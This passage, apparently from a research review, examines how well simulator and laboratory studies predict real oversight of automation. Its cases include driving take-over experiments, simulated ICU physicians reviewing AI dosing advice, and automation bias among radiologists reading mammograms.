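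### What the correlation of 0.97 measures

Eriksson and colleagues nevertheless claimed strong evidence of relative validity. They matched each road driver with a simulator driver of the same sex and similar age and experience, and randomly removed observations until both members of each pair had the same number. They then sorted all the times from each setting into one list, from shortest to longest, and correlated the two lists. The correlation was 0.97 for resuming control and 0.96 for handing it over.

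Sorting produces much of that agreement by itself. Suppose five matched pairs of drivers have these times:

| | Simulator times | Road times | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their original pairs | 2, 9, 3, 5, 4 | 3, 4, 8, 2, 5 | about −0.2 |
| Each list sorted | 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | above 0.99 |

In the original pairs, drivers who are slow in the simulator tend, if anything, to be paired with drivers who are quick on the road. Sorting each list separately pairs the shortest simulator time with the shortest road time, and so on up to the longest, regardless of which drivers produced them. Because both lists now rise, they must correlate positively. The correlation is usually high when both sets of times have the same general shape, as reaction times tend to, with most values close together and a few very long ones.

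A sorted correlation is useful for comparing the shapes of two distributions. Here it shows that both settings produced a long tail of slow responses. Eriksson and colleagues sensibly conclude that designers should allow for slow drivers instead of planning around the average. But the correlation would be the same if every simulator time were doubled or increased by ten seconds.

Relative validity concerns differences between conditions, and this study had only two: resuming control and handing it over. At the median, resuming control took 0.36 seconds longer than handing it over in the simulator, but 0.10 seconds less on the road. Because the order reversed, the result doesn't meet even Blaauw's looser definition. However, the road difference is so small relative to the spread of the times that it could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that resuming control is faster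 than handing it over on the road.

Ratings of workload and of the system's usefulness did not differ significantly between the groups, which Eriksson and colleagues count as further support. With only 12 people on the road, the study could have missed a fairly large difference. The same research group later cited the comparison in *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* as evidence of its simulation software's behavioural validity, but noted that drivers were about 30% faster on the road.

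### Validation studies in Monash, Munich and Kempten

At Monash University in Australia, 20 people took part in on-road and simulated drives and rated how willing they would be to resume control and how safe they felt in various situations. The ratings from the two settings were similar enough that Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Validation of a driving simulator for research into human factors issues* that the simulator had behavioural validity. But a willingness rating is a driver's prediction of their own behaviour, and it doesn't show when they would take the wheel or whether they would notice that they needed to.

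A study in Munich came closer to testing behaviour. Albers (2024), in *Usability Assessments in User Studies on Human-Machine Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, ran the same experiment in a fixed-base simulator and in an instrumented car on a test track. She compared two designs for an automated car's displays and controls, using observations as well as ratings, and applied equivalence tests. The results suggested that the simulator had relative but not absolute validity.

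Albers also concluded that design problems that appear in the simulator are likely to be more pronounced on the track. A carmaker could therefore use a simulator to find a confusing display but would probably underestimate how much trouble it causes. The study examined how easily people can use a working system, so it does not show whether they notice when one has gone wrong.

Wei, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development*, had 22 professional drivers rate two lane-keeping systems on a proving ground and then in a moving-base simulator in Kempten, Germany. Most ratings did not differ significantly between the two settings, and the researchers concluded that the simulator had absolute validity for those ratings. The ratings that did differ included how strongly one of the systems intervened.

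However, everyone drove the real car first. The drivers may have remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them, which would make the simulator look better than it is. Starting half of them in the simulator would have revealed this. The drivers were also all men who test cars for a living, so the sample offers little guidance on how ordinary owners judge these systems.

### Why road-test averages look so fast

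A much larger body of data seems to show that drivers respond far faster on real roads. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) compares two mean take-over times. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, mostly of simulator studies, gives 2.72 seconds across 520 cases. Road tests by four manufacturers, which Favarò and colleagues analysed also in 2019, give 1.14 seconds across 1,143 cases.

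Liang and colleagues warn that researchers should consider this difference when they apply simulator results. But the drivers in the two datasets had different tasks. The manufacturers employed trained test drivers, whose job was to watch the road and who knew that a prototype might fail at any time. Simulator participants are usually members of the public, and in many studies they read, watch a video or do a memory task until the takeover request comes.

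Trained drivers on real roads differ from untrained drivers in simulators in at least two ways, training and setting, so comparing their average response times can't isolate the effect of either. Eriksson and colleagues cite an average of about one second for people driving manually to respond to a sudden event, which is close to the test drivers' 1.14 seconds. The simplest explanation is that the test drivers were behaving like attentive ordinary drivers. Researchers would have to give test drivers the same task in a simulator to isolate the simulator's effect.

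The manufacturers also differed more than the road tests did from the simulators. Their means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so at least one group of test drivers was slower than the simulator average. A simple average of four means with that range could not be lower than 1.40 seconds, so the overall figure of 1.14 must be weighted toward the manufacturers with the fastest drivers, presumably because they reported more cases.

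Simulator averages combine times that vary just as much. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarize, young drivers without a side task took 2.58 seconds to resume control in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The drivers in the Tesla study took 3.08 seconds on a real motorway, longer than the simulator average, probably because nothing required them to hurry. Using that figure instead of the manufacturers' would suggest that people resume control more slowly on the road than in a simulator.

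### The critique of take-over experiments

De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) argue in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that even if drivers responded equally fast in both settings, the simulator might be presenting a situation that rarely occurs on real roads. Stanton had also worked on the Tesla comparison, and all three admit that they had taken part enthusiastically in this kind of research.

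De Winter and colleagues trace the usual design to a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, in which drivers busy with a visually demanding task had five or seven seconds to take control of an automated car. Of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis, 96% used a simulator, and 93% of the reported take-over times followed a request to take control. In road tests in the United States, by contrast, the human started about three quarters of 159,840 recorded disengagements (occasions on which the automation stopped driving).

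De Winter and colleagues also doubt that the usual seven-second warning makes technical sense. To give that much warning at 120 km/h, the car would have to recognise the obstacle from 233 metres away. If its sensors are that good, it could probably brake or steer around the obstacle without help. For foreseeable events such as roadworks or a motorway exit, it could use a map to give drivers 20 seconds or more.

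Researchers may favor time budgets of five to seven seconds because these produce convenient data. With less time, some participants crash and leave no usable measurement. With much more, response times become long and varied, which makes differences between conditions harder to detect. Sessions are also short, with a median driving time of 36 minutes, so drivers have little chance to become drowsy.

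De Winter and colleagues' critique includes replies to objections from reviewers and colleagues. One objection is that future cars may issue requests more often as their technology improves. They reply that drivers can't rely on a car that sometimes fails to ask, and that a car that always knew when it needed help could just as well do the whole task itself. The second claim seems hasty, because recognising a problem can be easier than solving it. A car might detect that fog has blocked its camera's view and still be unable to drive through the fog.

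Another objection is that more take-over studies are needed because research on tired drivers is lacking. The reply cites experiments of one and a half to three hours in which drivers grew tired but still took over quickly. Participants also get faster as they learn to expect requests, which counteracts any effect of fatigue. De Winter and colleagues suggest that studying fatigue may require recordings of everyday driving.

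Some researchers make the ambitious claim that much of what take-over experiments have found was already available in decades of research on how quickly drivers brake. Critics object that findings from manual driving don't apply to automated driving. The researchers reply that if results depend so heavily on context, experiments should use real automated cars instead of simulators. But a result may carry over between some contexts and not others. For example, a driver who has been watching a film has to work out what is happening around her before she can act, and a simulator can reproduce that problem, unlike an old braking study.

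The disengagement figures also need caution because, like the 1.14-second average, they come from test drivers, whose job is to prevent accidents and who may step in long before the car would have failed. In private cars, disengagements can have causes other than someone catching an error. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, some owners of Teslas with Autopilot or a test version of its successor, Full Self-Driving, said they had switched the system off by accident while holding the wheel. In other cases, the car ended automated driving because the owner had stopped paying attention.

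A car can't issue a takeover request for a failure it doesn't detect. De Winter and colleagues point to Autopilot crashes in which the system missed the hazard and gave no warning. In an experiment that begins with a takeover request, the driver has already been told that she needs to act, so the experiment can't measure whether she would have realised this herself.

### Failures without a warning

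*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments that engineers at Volvo ran on a track in Sweden. The 106 drivers who took part used a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. The researchers had told them to supervise the car and intervene if necessary, so they were not free to do other things.

The car followed another vehicle at about 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary dummy car or a full garbage bag about three seconds away. No take-over request sounded. In the first experiment the car braked by itself, but the 76 drivers in the other two had to act to avoid a collision.

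Of those 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Some had received detailed training about a week earlier on what the system could not do. Reminders during the drive kept drivers' eyes on the road and, in some groups, their hands on the wheel, but people in these groups crashed too. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. The students in the life-support experiment made a similar mistake by following the wrong diagnosis even after opening every relevant reading.

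This result weakens the case for two common measures of oversight. Cameras can record where a driver is looking, and sensors can detect whether she is holding the wheel, but neither measures whether she is ready to overrule the car. Researchers who measured only glances and hand position in a simulator could judge a display successful even if it did nothing to prevent crashes.

The 28% figure is unlikely to have absolute validity for public roads. The participants were Volvo employees, who may have trusted the company's car more than other drivers would. They drove on a closed track with a safety driver on board, and hitting a dummy car or a garbage bag is not very frightening. These conditions probably made them slower to intervene. On the other hand, they had only half an hour to get used to the car, whereas owners may go months without a failure. The estimate is also imprecise, since 21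 crashes among 76 drivers are compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 39%.

*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) reanalysed data from 54 of these drivers and found three patterns of behaviour earlier in the drive that were associated with crashing. The aim was to develop an algorithm that could identify at-risk drivers before anything went wrong. The patterns came from a single track and a few types of event, so they would need to be tested with other drivers and hazards.

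Simulators can also stage failures without a warning. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to simulated hazards while either driving manually or supervising a car that steered itself. When supervising, they began to brake or steer later and so came closer to a collision. The simulator needs only relative validity for this finding to apply on the road, but it may not reproduce manual driving and supervision equally well. Steering keeps a manual driver busy even in a simulator, whereas a supervisor has little to do except watch, and may watch less carefully when no real crash is possible.

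Researchers can check some simulator findings against records of ordinary driving. Safe-D (2021), a US university research programme, ran a simulator experiment on failures without a warning to address a gap it saw in the research. It also used crashes and near-crashes from a large naturalistic study, in which instruments record people's everyday driving, to develop models that predict when drivers brake and how they steer. Such records capture real danger and real motives, but a model based on people who were driving themselves may not describe someone who has been watching an automated car drive for half an hour.

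## Simulated wards and image-reading experiments with AI advice

Researchers study dangerous medical advice without risk to patients by putting clinicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin in the bed, or by running a reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images whose correct answers are known. Two such experiments seem to contradict each other. In a simulated intensive care unit, physicians stopped 83% of an AI's dangerous recommendations. In a reader study, radiologists rated only 20% to 46% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Besides realism, the experiments differed in several other ways that could explain the better result in the ward.

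### Six patients in a simulated intensive care unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 intensive care physicians in London to treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room contained a mannequin, a monitor showing vital signs, a paper chart and a screen for the AI. A researcher played the nurse and gave only scripted answers. Each case ran as follows:

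1. The physician examines the mannequin, reads the chart and questions the nurse.
2. She chooses doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. She also rates her confidence and says whether she would like a senior colleague's opinion.
3. The screen shows the AI's recommended doses and four kinds of explanation.
4. She says how far she agrees, then answers the questions from step 2 again.
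5. She says whether she would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

The physicians had no time limit. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe. The first was always safe, so that physicians began with some trust in the system. The physicians knew the AI had done well on past patient records but nobody had tested it on new patients.

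In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. With so few people, the true rate of switching could be from about 1% to 18%.

### Where the 92% comes from

The physicians said they would stop 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%) and 44 of the 152 safe ones (29%). These rates give a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a criterion of −0.2, so as a group the physicians leaned slightly toward rejecting advice.

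Festor and colleagues' headline figure of 92% for unsafe advice includes seven cases in which the physician did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior colleague would probably have rejected it. That assumption is reasonable, but the 29% figure for safe advice leaves such requests out, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Physicians asked for a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations. If these requests were counted too, the figure for safe advice would be between 36% and 65%, depending on how often the same physician both stopped the dose and asked for a senior opinion.

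Many of these requests also had little to do with the AI. Physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, and this rose to 57% after unsafe advice. Junior physicians asked more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%), which may reflect how hospitals expect them to work.

Even the 83% is probably higher than it would be in practice. Festor and colleagues defined unsafe advice as an extreme dose, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. When they piloted the cases on doctors from their own research group, 93% of the answers agreed with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They acknowledge that using extreme doses may inflate the stopping rate. Each case also ended with a direct question about stopping the machine, which may inflate the rate too by prompting a check that a busy physician might never make.

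The 29% is harder to interpret. Nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own first doses varied widely even though they all had the same information. A physician who stops a "safe" recommendation may just prefer a different treatment.

### Physicians who reject advice can still move toward it

Because each physician had chosen a dose before seeing the advice, the researchers could measure how far the advice moved her:

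influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

An influence score of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Suppose she first chooses 0.20 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, the AI recommends 0.60, and she settles on 0.30. She has moved 0.10 of the 0.40 between her first dose and the AI's, so her score is 0.25. If she also says she would stop the AI's dose, she has caught the error but still prescribes 50% more than she first intended.

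In the experiment, noradrenaline doses shifted by 0.08 on average after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. Influence scores did not differ significantly between the two, but unsafe recommendations were much farther from what physicians had chosen, so the same score corresponded to a bigger change in dose. The physicians whose doses changed most tended to ask for a second opinion, which in practice might have corrected the dose. Still, a stopping rate alone would not have shown the shift.

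Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed data from the same experiment for the 19 physicians whose eye movements they could record. These physicians' final noradrenaline doses were on average 0.30 away from the unsafe recommendations and 0.04 away from the safe ones. Their first doses had differed from the group's average by about 0.04. The gap between the unsafe recommendations and the physicians' final doses was therefore roughly seven times the usual disagreement between colleagues, and a physician who had just named her own dose could notice that without further investigation.

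The eye-tracking data are consistent with this. Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations, or pauses of the gaze, against 704 when it was safe), but they did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often. The explanations averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that explanations don't help. The relative increase for the explanations was 25%, not far below the 37% for the whole screen, and the sample was too small to tell the two apart. The explanations were identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so they gave physicians no sign of the error. Most of the physicians recorded were junior; only 6 of the 19 were senior, compared with 55% of the full group.

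After the experiment, physicians gave the explanations an average usefulness rating of 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. A researcher who relied on the ratings alone would have overestimated how much the explanations mattered.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

Studies of clinicians working with AI are far more often about image reading than treatment. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 such studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. They found that 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and 26 concerned treatment decisions.

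*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They were given suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The group sizes and average experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

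| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three experience groups performed almost equally well, so a study with only correct advice would have made experience look irrelevant. The most experienced readers still rated more than half of the images incorrectly when the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave median ratings of nine out of ten for the AI's accuracy and two for their own skill, although the AI was wrong on about a quarter of the images.

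These figures don't show how much of the drop the wrong advice caused, because no one read the mammograms without AI. The 12 images with wrong suggestions might have been harder than the others. Even if they were equally hard, correct suggestions probably raised accuracy above what readers would have managed alone, so the gap between the columns would overstate the harm from wrong suggestions.

### What a baseline without advice adds

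In a simple online simulation in Australia, reported in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues asked 34 medical students to diagnose nine patients. For each patient, the student read a short description and gave a provisional diagnosis, then saw a chest X-ray and gave a final diagnosis. Six of the nine X-rays came with findings that the students believed were from an AI. The findings were correct in three cases and plausible but wrong in the other three. The researchers warned the students that the system made occasional mistakes and told them to double-check it.

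Students were right 81% of the time with correct findings, 60% with none and 49% with wrong ones. Compared with no findings, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher with correct findings and 11 points lower with wrong ones. Without the no-findings condition, the study would have shown only the combined gap of 32 points. Lyell and colleagues give no significance test, and with about 102 answers per condition, the 11-point drop could be due to chance.

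Lyell and colleagues call their simulation low-fidelity and argue that a simulation only has to capture the essential part of the decision. Clinicians should have the information and tools they would expect at work, which is why the students could zoom in on the X-rays and adjust the contrast. This is close to what Hamstra and colleagues call functional task alignment. The approach works well for a decision made at a screen, but the simulation could not show whether a student would have ordered another test or called a colleague.

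Other reader studies with a baseline have found larger harm. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 readers from the British breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. Among cancers that the AI missed, the median reader caught 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and the AI system actually made the errors, so the errors are more representative than invented ones.

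However, the same readers also raised fewer false alarms on healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they cleared, rose from 21% to 39%, but it should have fallen if they had simply followed the AI. Everyone read the cases without AI first, so both changes may be partly because readers were less inclined to call women back for more tests the second time.

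False marks misled readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine people examined brain scans for weak spots in the arteries. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy artery, the share of scans that inexperienced readers considered unremarkable fell to 23%, from 63% without the AI. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 30 readings, but the unaided readings show that inexperienced readers were less suspicious without the AI.

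### Why the ward and the mammograms gave different results

The table compares the intensive care simulation with Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

| | Simulated ward | Mammogram reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Extreme doses | Wrong BI-RADS category |
| How often the advice was wrong | 2 of 6 cases | 12 of 50 cases |
| Own answer recorded before the advice | Yes | No |
| What counted as success | Saying she would stop the dose | Giving the correct category |
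| Success with wrong advice | 83% | 20% to 46% |

The failure rates were similar, so they can't account for much of the gap. The definitions of success differed a great deal. A physician could succeed by rejecting a dangerous dose, even if she preferred a poor one, whereas a radiologist who rejected the wrong category failed if he then chose another wrong one. The mammogram figures therefore understate how often radiologists disagreed with the AI.

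The errors also differed in how easy they were to notice. An extreme dose is obviously dangerous, but neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart. Readers made mistakes on about one image in five even when the suggestion was correct.

Time may have mattered too. The physicians with eye-tracking data averaged 5.4 minutes on each patient. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Taib and colleagues' readers spent 25 to 34 seconds on each case, depending on how many marks the AI displayed. If Dratsch and colleagues' readers worked at a similar pace, they had about a tenth as long or less to notice that something was wrong.

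It isn't clear that the simulated ward had higher fidelity than the image-reading experiments. Radiologists, like loan officers, work largely on a screen, so their work is easy to reproduce. The ward looked far more elaborate, but it asked physicians to choose doses directly. Festor and colleagues note that intensive care physicians usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the doses. Each physician also made only one treatment decision per patient, so they never saw the patient respond to it, and they had no other patients to attend to at the same time.

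Festor and colleagues present their results as showing the value of high-fidelity evaluation. The simulation let them study things that a written case would have missed, including the nurse's influence and where physicians looked in the room. But they had no low-fidelity comparison group, so they can't show that the realism changed how many errors physicians caught.

### Recording a judgement before the advice

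It seems plausible that physicians resisted bad advice because they had already committed to a dose. An overseer who has formed her own view can compare it with the machine's answer, and she may be reluctant to abandon a number she has just given a nurse.

The most direct test suggests the opposite. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, and finally with advice and a heatmap showing which parts of the image the AI had relied on. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step. The radiologists saw the advice before deciding on some of these cases and gave their own rating first on others.

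Without heatmaps, readers followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before rating the case. When they saw it afterward, they changed a correct rating to match it in 61 of 180 (34%). The figures aren't quite comparable, because the 36% includes cases in which a reader would have chosen the wrong category anyway. Rating first may therefore have protected readers by even less than two points. But if the 360 decisions were independent, the data would be compatible with a benefit of up to about 12 points, and the real uncertainty is greater because there were only six readers.

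AuntMinnieEurope reports that a safer workflow may require radiologists to read each image and write down their impression before they see the AI's advice. These results give little support to that suggestion, although the practice might help in other ways, for example by allowing later checks of how often the AI changes radiologists' minds.

Heatmaps appeared to have a much larger effect, with both rates falling to about 17%. But readers saw them in the last round, on images they had already read twice. The heatmaps also presumably reflected the AI's original calculation, not the altered category, so they may have conflicted with the wrong advice, which would not happen with a system's real mistakes.

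Recording a first judgement lets researchers compare each participant with herself and distinguish an overseer who was persuaded into a mistake from one who would have made the same mistake alone. They can also ask participants why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who changed a category said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

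Asking participants to decide before they see the software's answer may alter the behaviour under study. In many workplaces, that answer is already on the screen when the overseer opens the case, so the experiment would measure more deliberate oversight than people practise there.

### Advice from language models

Simulations with language models show that results depend on which decision researchers score. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists given risk estimates from a language model rated breast images and chose the next step in each patient's care. When an estimate was wrong, the accuracy of their BI-RADS ratings did not fall significantly, but their choices about care became significantly worse. Among the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the care plan to follow the wrong estimate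 19.4% of the time. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in 4.3% of evaluations.

A researcher who recorded only the categories could have concluded that the trainees resisted bad advice fairly well. The care plan matters more to the patient because it determines whether she has a biopsy or goes home. Most reader studies record only the interpretation of the image, and this result suggests that they may miss some of the harm from bad advice.

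Clinicians can also fail to benefit from a language model that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, now an old model. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the model alone scored 92%. In the image-reading experiments, the advice was a single category or a mark beside the picture. A physician using a chatbot has to decide what to ask and how much of the answer to use, so results from one kind of advice may not apply to the other.

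Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Sánchez also cites a trial in which erroneous advice from a language model misled physicians who had been taught about AI's limitations. Both trials measured short-term performance on set cases, so they can't show what physicians do after using such a system daily for a year.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out what protected the physicians in the simulated ward, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time while keeping the clinical task the same. They could use the sepsis cases for this and change four things:

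| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulated ward | The same information on a laptop |
| Error | Extreme dose | Moderately wrong dose |
| First judgement | Physician chooses a dose, then sees the advice | Advice is visible from the start |
| Time | No limit | One minute |

Each physician would see both an extreme and a moderate error. The researchers would randomly assign her setting, her time limit and whether she had to choose a dose first. Some cases would come without advice as a baseline. The researchers would record whether she stopped the recommendation and what she finally prescribed. Crossing these features is efficient because every physician contributes to every comparison. Radiology researchers already use smaller versions of the design. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, for example, combined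 two kinds of introductory tutorial with two kinds of AI output.

The main obstacle is recruitment. If physicians stop 83% of errors in the ward and 68% on a laptop, researchers need about 125 wrong recommendations in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two per physician, that means roughly 125 physicians in total, more than three times as many as Festor and colleagues recruited. Researchers would need about four times that total to learn whether a difference of that size between settings appears only under time pressure.

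A much smaller study could settle the question about fidelity by giving the original six cases, with the same advice and questions, to another 38 intensive care physicians on laptops. It would reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, but the gap between the simulated ward and the mammogram readers is 37 to 63 points. If these physicians also stopped about 83% of the unsafe doses, the mannequin, monitors and nurse could explain very little of that gap.

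## The same medical work in the laboratory and in the clinic

Image reading allows a more direct test of whether laboratory results hold in practice than driving or intensive care does, because the same clinician can read the same images in both settings. For a mammogram, the clinic has a record of the radiologist's original decision, and later tests show whether the patient had cancer. Apart from chance, any difference between the two readings should therefore come from the setting.

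Most of these comparisons are about reading images rather than oversight, so they can show whether a radiologist's skill and decision criterion are the same in a laboratory as at work, but not whether she would catch an AI's mistakes.

### Radiologists rereading their own cases

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) gave nine experienced radiologists mammograms that they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. Both sets contained more cancers than normal screening does. The researchers compared the radiologists' laboratory recommendations with the original clinical ones. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and they also differed less from one another there.

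Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found the opposite in Australia. Ten expert readers each received 200 examinations that they had reported in the previous five years. Five read their set twice, once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory with the same monitors and software. The other five read theirs only in the laboratory, without the patient's earlier mammograms, which readers normally use for comparison. Overall accuracy was significantly higher in the test than in the original clinical reports in four of the 15 comparisons, and did not differ significantly in the other 11.

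Two of those four came from tests in the reader's own clinic, so the room is probably not what matters. *Radiologist Self-training* supports this, finding no significant overall difference between Australian radiologists who read test sets at workshops and others who read them at their workplaces, although people who attend workshops may differ from those who don't.

Soh and colleagues also measured how far each reader's two sets of answers agreed, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. With two readings of each case, W converts to a rank correlation of about 2W − 1, so a W of 0.5 means the two readings are unrelated.

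| Readings compared | W | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical report and test in own clinic | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Clinical report and laboratory test | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Clinical report and laboratory test without earlier images | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Same laboratory test twice (five other readers) | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Soh and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.8 acceptable, which sounds better than a correlation of 0.44. But the last row gives a rough ceiling, because experts who read the same images twice under identical conditions reached only 0.54. Much of the disagreement between clinic and test is therefore ordinary inconsistency. The researchers reasonably conclude that a test can describe a group of readers fairly well, but it is a less reliable guide to any one reader.

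### How the choice of cases can create a difference

The better performance in Soh and colleagues' tests may come partly from how they built the sets. Each set was meant to contain 10 cancers the reader had caught and 10 she had missed but a colleague had found, though five sets had fewer missed cancers because there weren't enough. In a full set, the reader's clinical hit rate was 50% by design.

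Suppose a reader catches 80% of cancers, all equally hard to see, and a laboratory test includes 20 cancers, of which she caught 10 in the clinic. When she rereads the 20, she should catch about 16, so her hit rate rises from 50% to 80% without any change in skill, effort or setting. Real cancers vary in difficulty, and she is more likely to miss one that she missed before, so the true rise would be smaller, but some rise would occur even if the test had no effect on her. In the same way, a set made up mostly of cancers caught in the clinic would make her clinical hit rate look better than her laboratory one.

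Soh and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier research to differences in the information available in the laboratory and the clinic. In Gur and colleagues' study, readers had computer-aided detection (software that marks suspicious spots) only in the clinic. In another study, only the clinical readers had ultrasound and magnified images. Soh and colleagues kept the information the same in both settings, except where they deliberately removed the earlier mammograms.

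Extra images could well improve clinical performance. The software is less likely to, because large studies of its routine use found little or no benefit. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study also missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic, but cancer was far more common among the laboratory cases.

### Recalling patients who don't exist

Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019), in *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, had five experienced radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least two months apart. Twenty of the cases had cancer. In the first reading, the radiologists could recall as many women as they liked for more tests, and they recalled between 18.5% and 34% (median 25%). The Australian screening programme recommends a recall rate of 10% for a woman's first screening. The researchers limited the radiologists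 to 30 recalls in the second reading and 20 in the third.

| Median of five readers | No limit | 30 recalls (15%) | 20 recalls (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Healthy women cleared | 81% | 92% | 95% |

Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the high recall rate. The readers knew that no real woman would come back for tests, and they may have expected a laboratory set to contain many cancers. They also had no patient histories or earlier images, and may have recalled doubtful cases to be safe. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* supports this last reason. It reports that most studies find that earlier images reduce false alarms without changing how many cancers readers catch. The experiment itself can't separate these explanations.

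Some of the gap arises because cancer was more common in the test set than in ordinary screening. A perfect reader, who recalled only women with cancer, would recall 10% of the test set but only about 0.7% of women in ordinary screening. It is fairer to compare false alarms, meaning recalls of healthy women. The median reader recalled 19% of healthy women in the laboratory, about twice the roughly 9.5% that a clinic meeting the 10% benchmark would recall.

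The definition of a positive reading can also produce a high false-alarm rate. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists wrongly rated healthy women's mammograms as positive in 36% of readings. More than half of those ratings were "probably benign". If that category counts as negative, the rate falls to 16%.

The limits on recalls seem to have changed the readers' criterion much more than their ability. The medians in the table give a d′ of about 1.7 without a limit and 1.8 with the strictest one, while the criterion rises from about 0 to 0.76. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues describe this as a decline in performance, partly because the area under the curve fell from 0.84 to 0.75. But readers gave confidence ratings only for the cases they recalled, and fewer ratings would probably lower the area by themselves.

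The experiment also doesn't show that a 10% limit would make readers miss as many cancers in a clinic. With 20 recalls for 20 cancers, a reader can catch them all only by raising no false alarms. In ordinary screening, the same limit allows about 14 recalls for each cancer.

Recall targets may also explain why Gur and colleagues' radiologists differed less in the clinic. Without a target, each reader has to decide how much suspicion justifies a recall, and the five readers in this study set very different thresholds. An oversight experiment has the same problem if participants can reject as many outputs as they like without penalty.

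### Computer-aided detection in studies and in use

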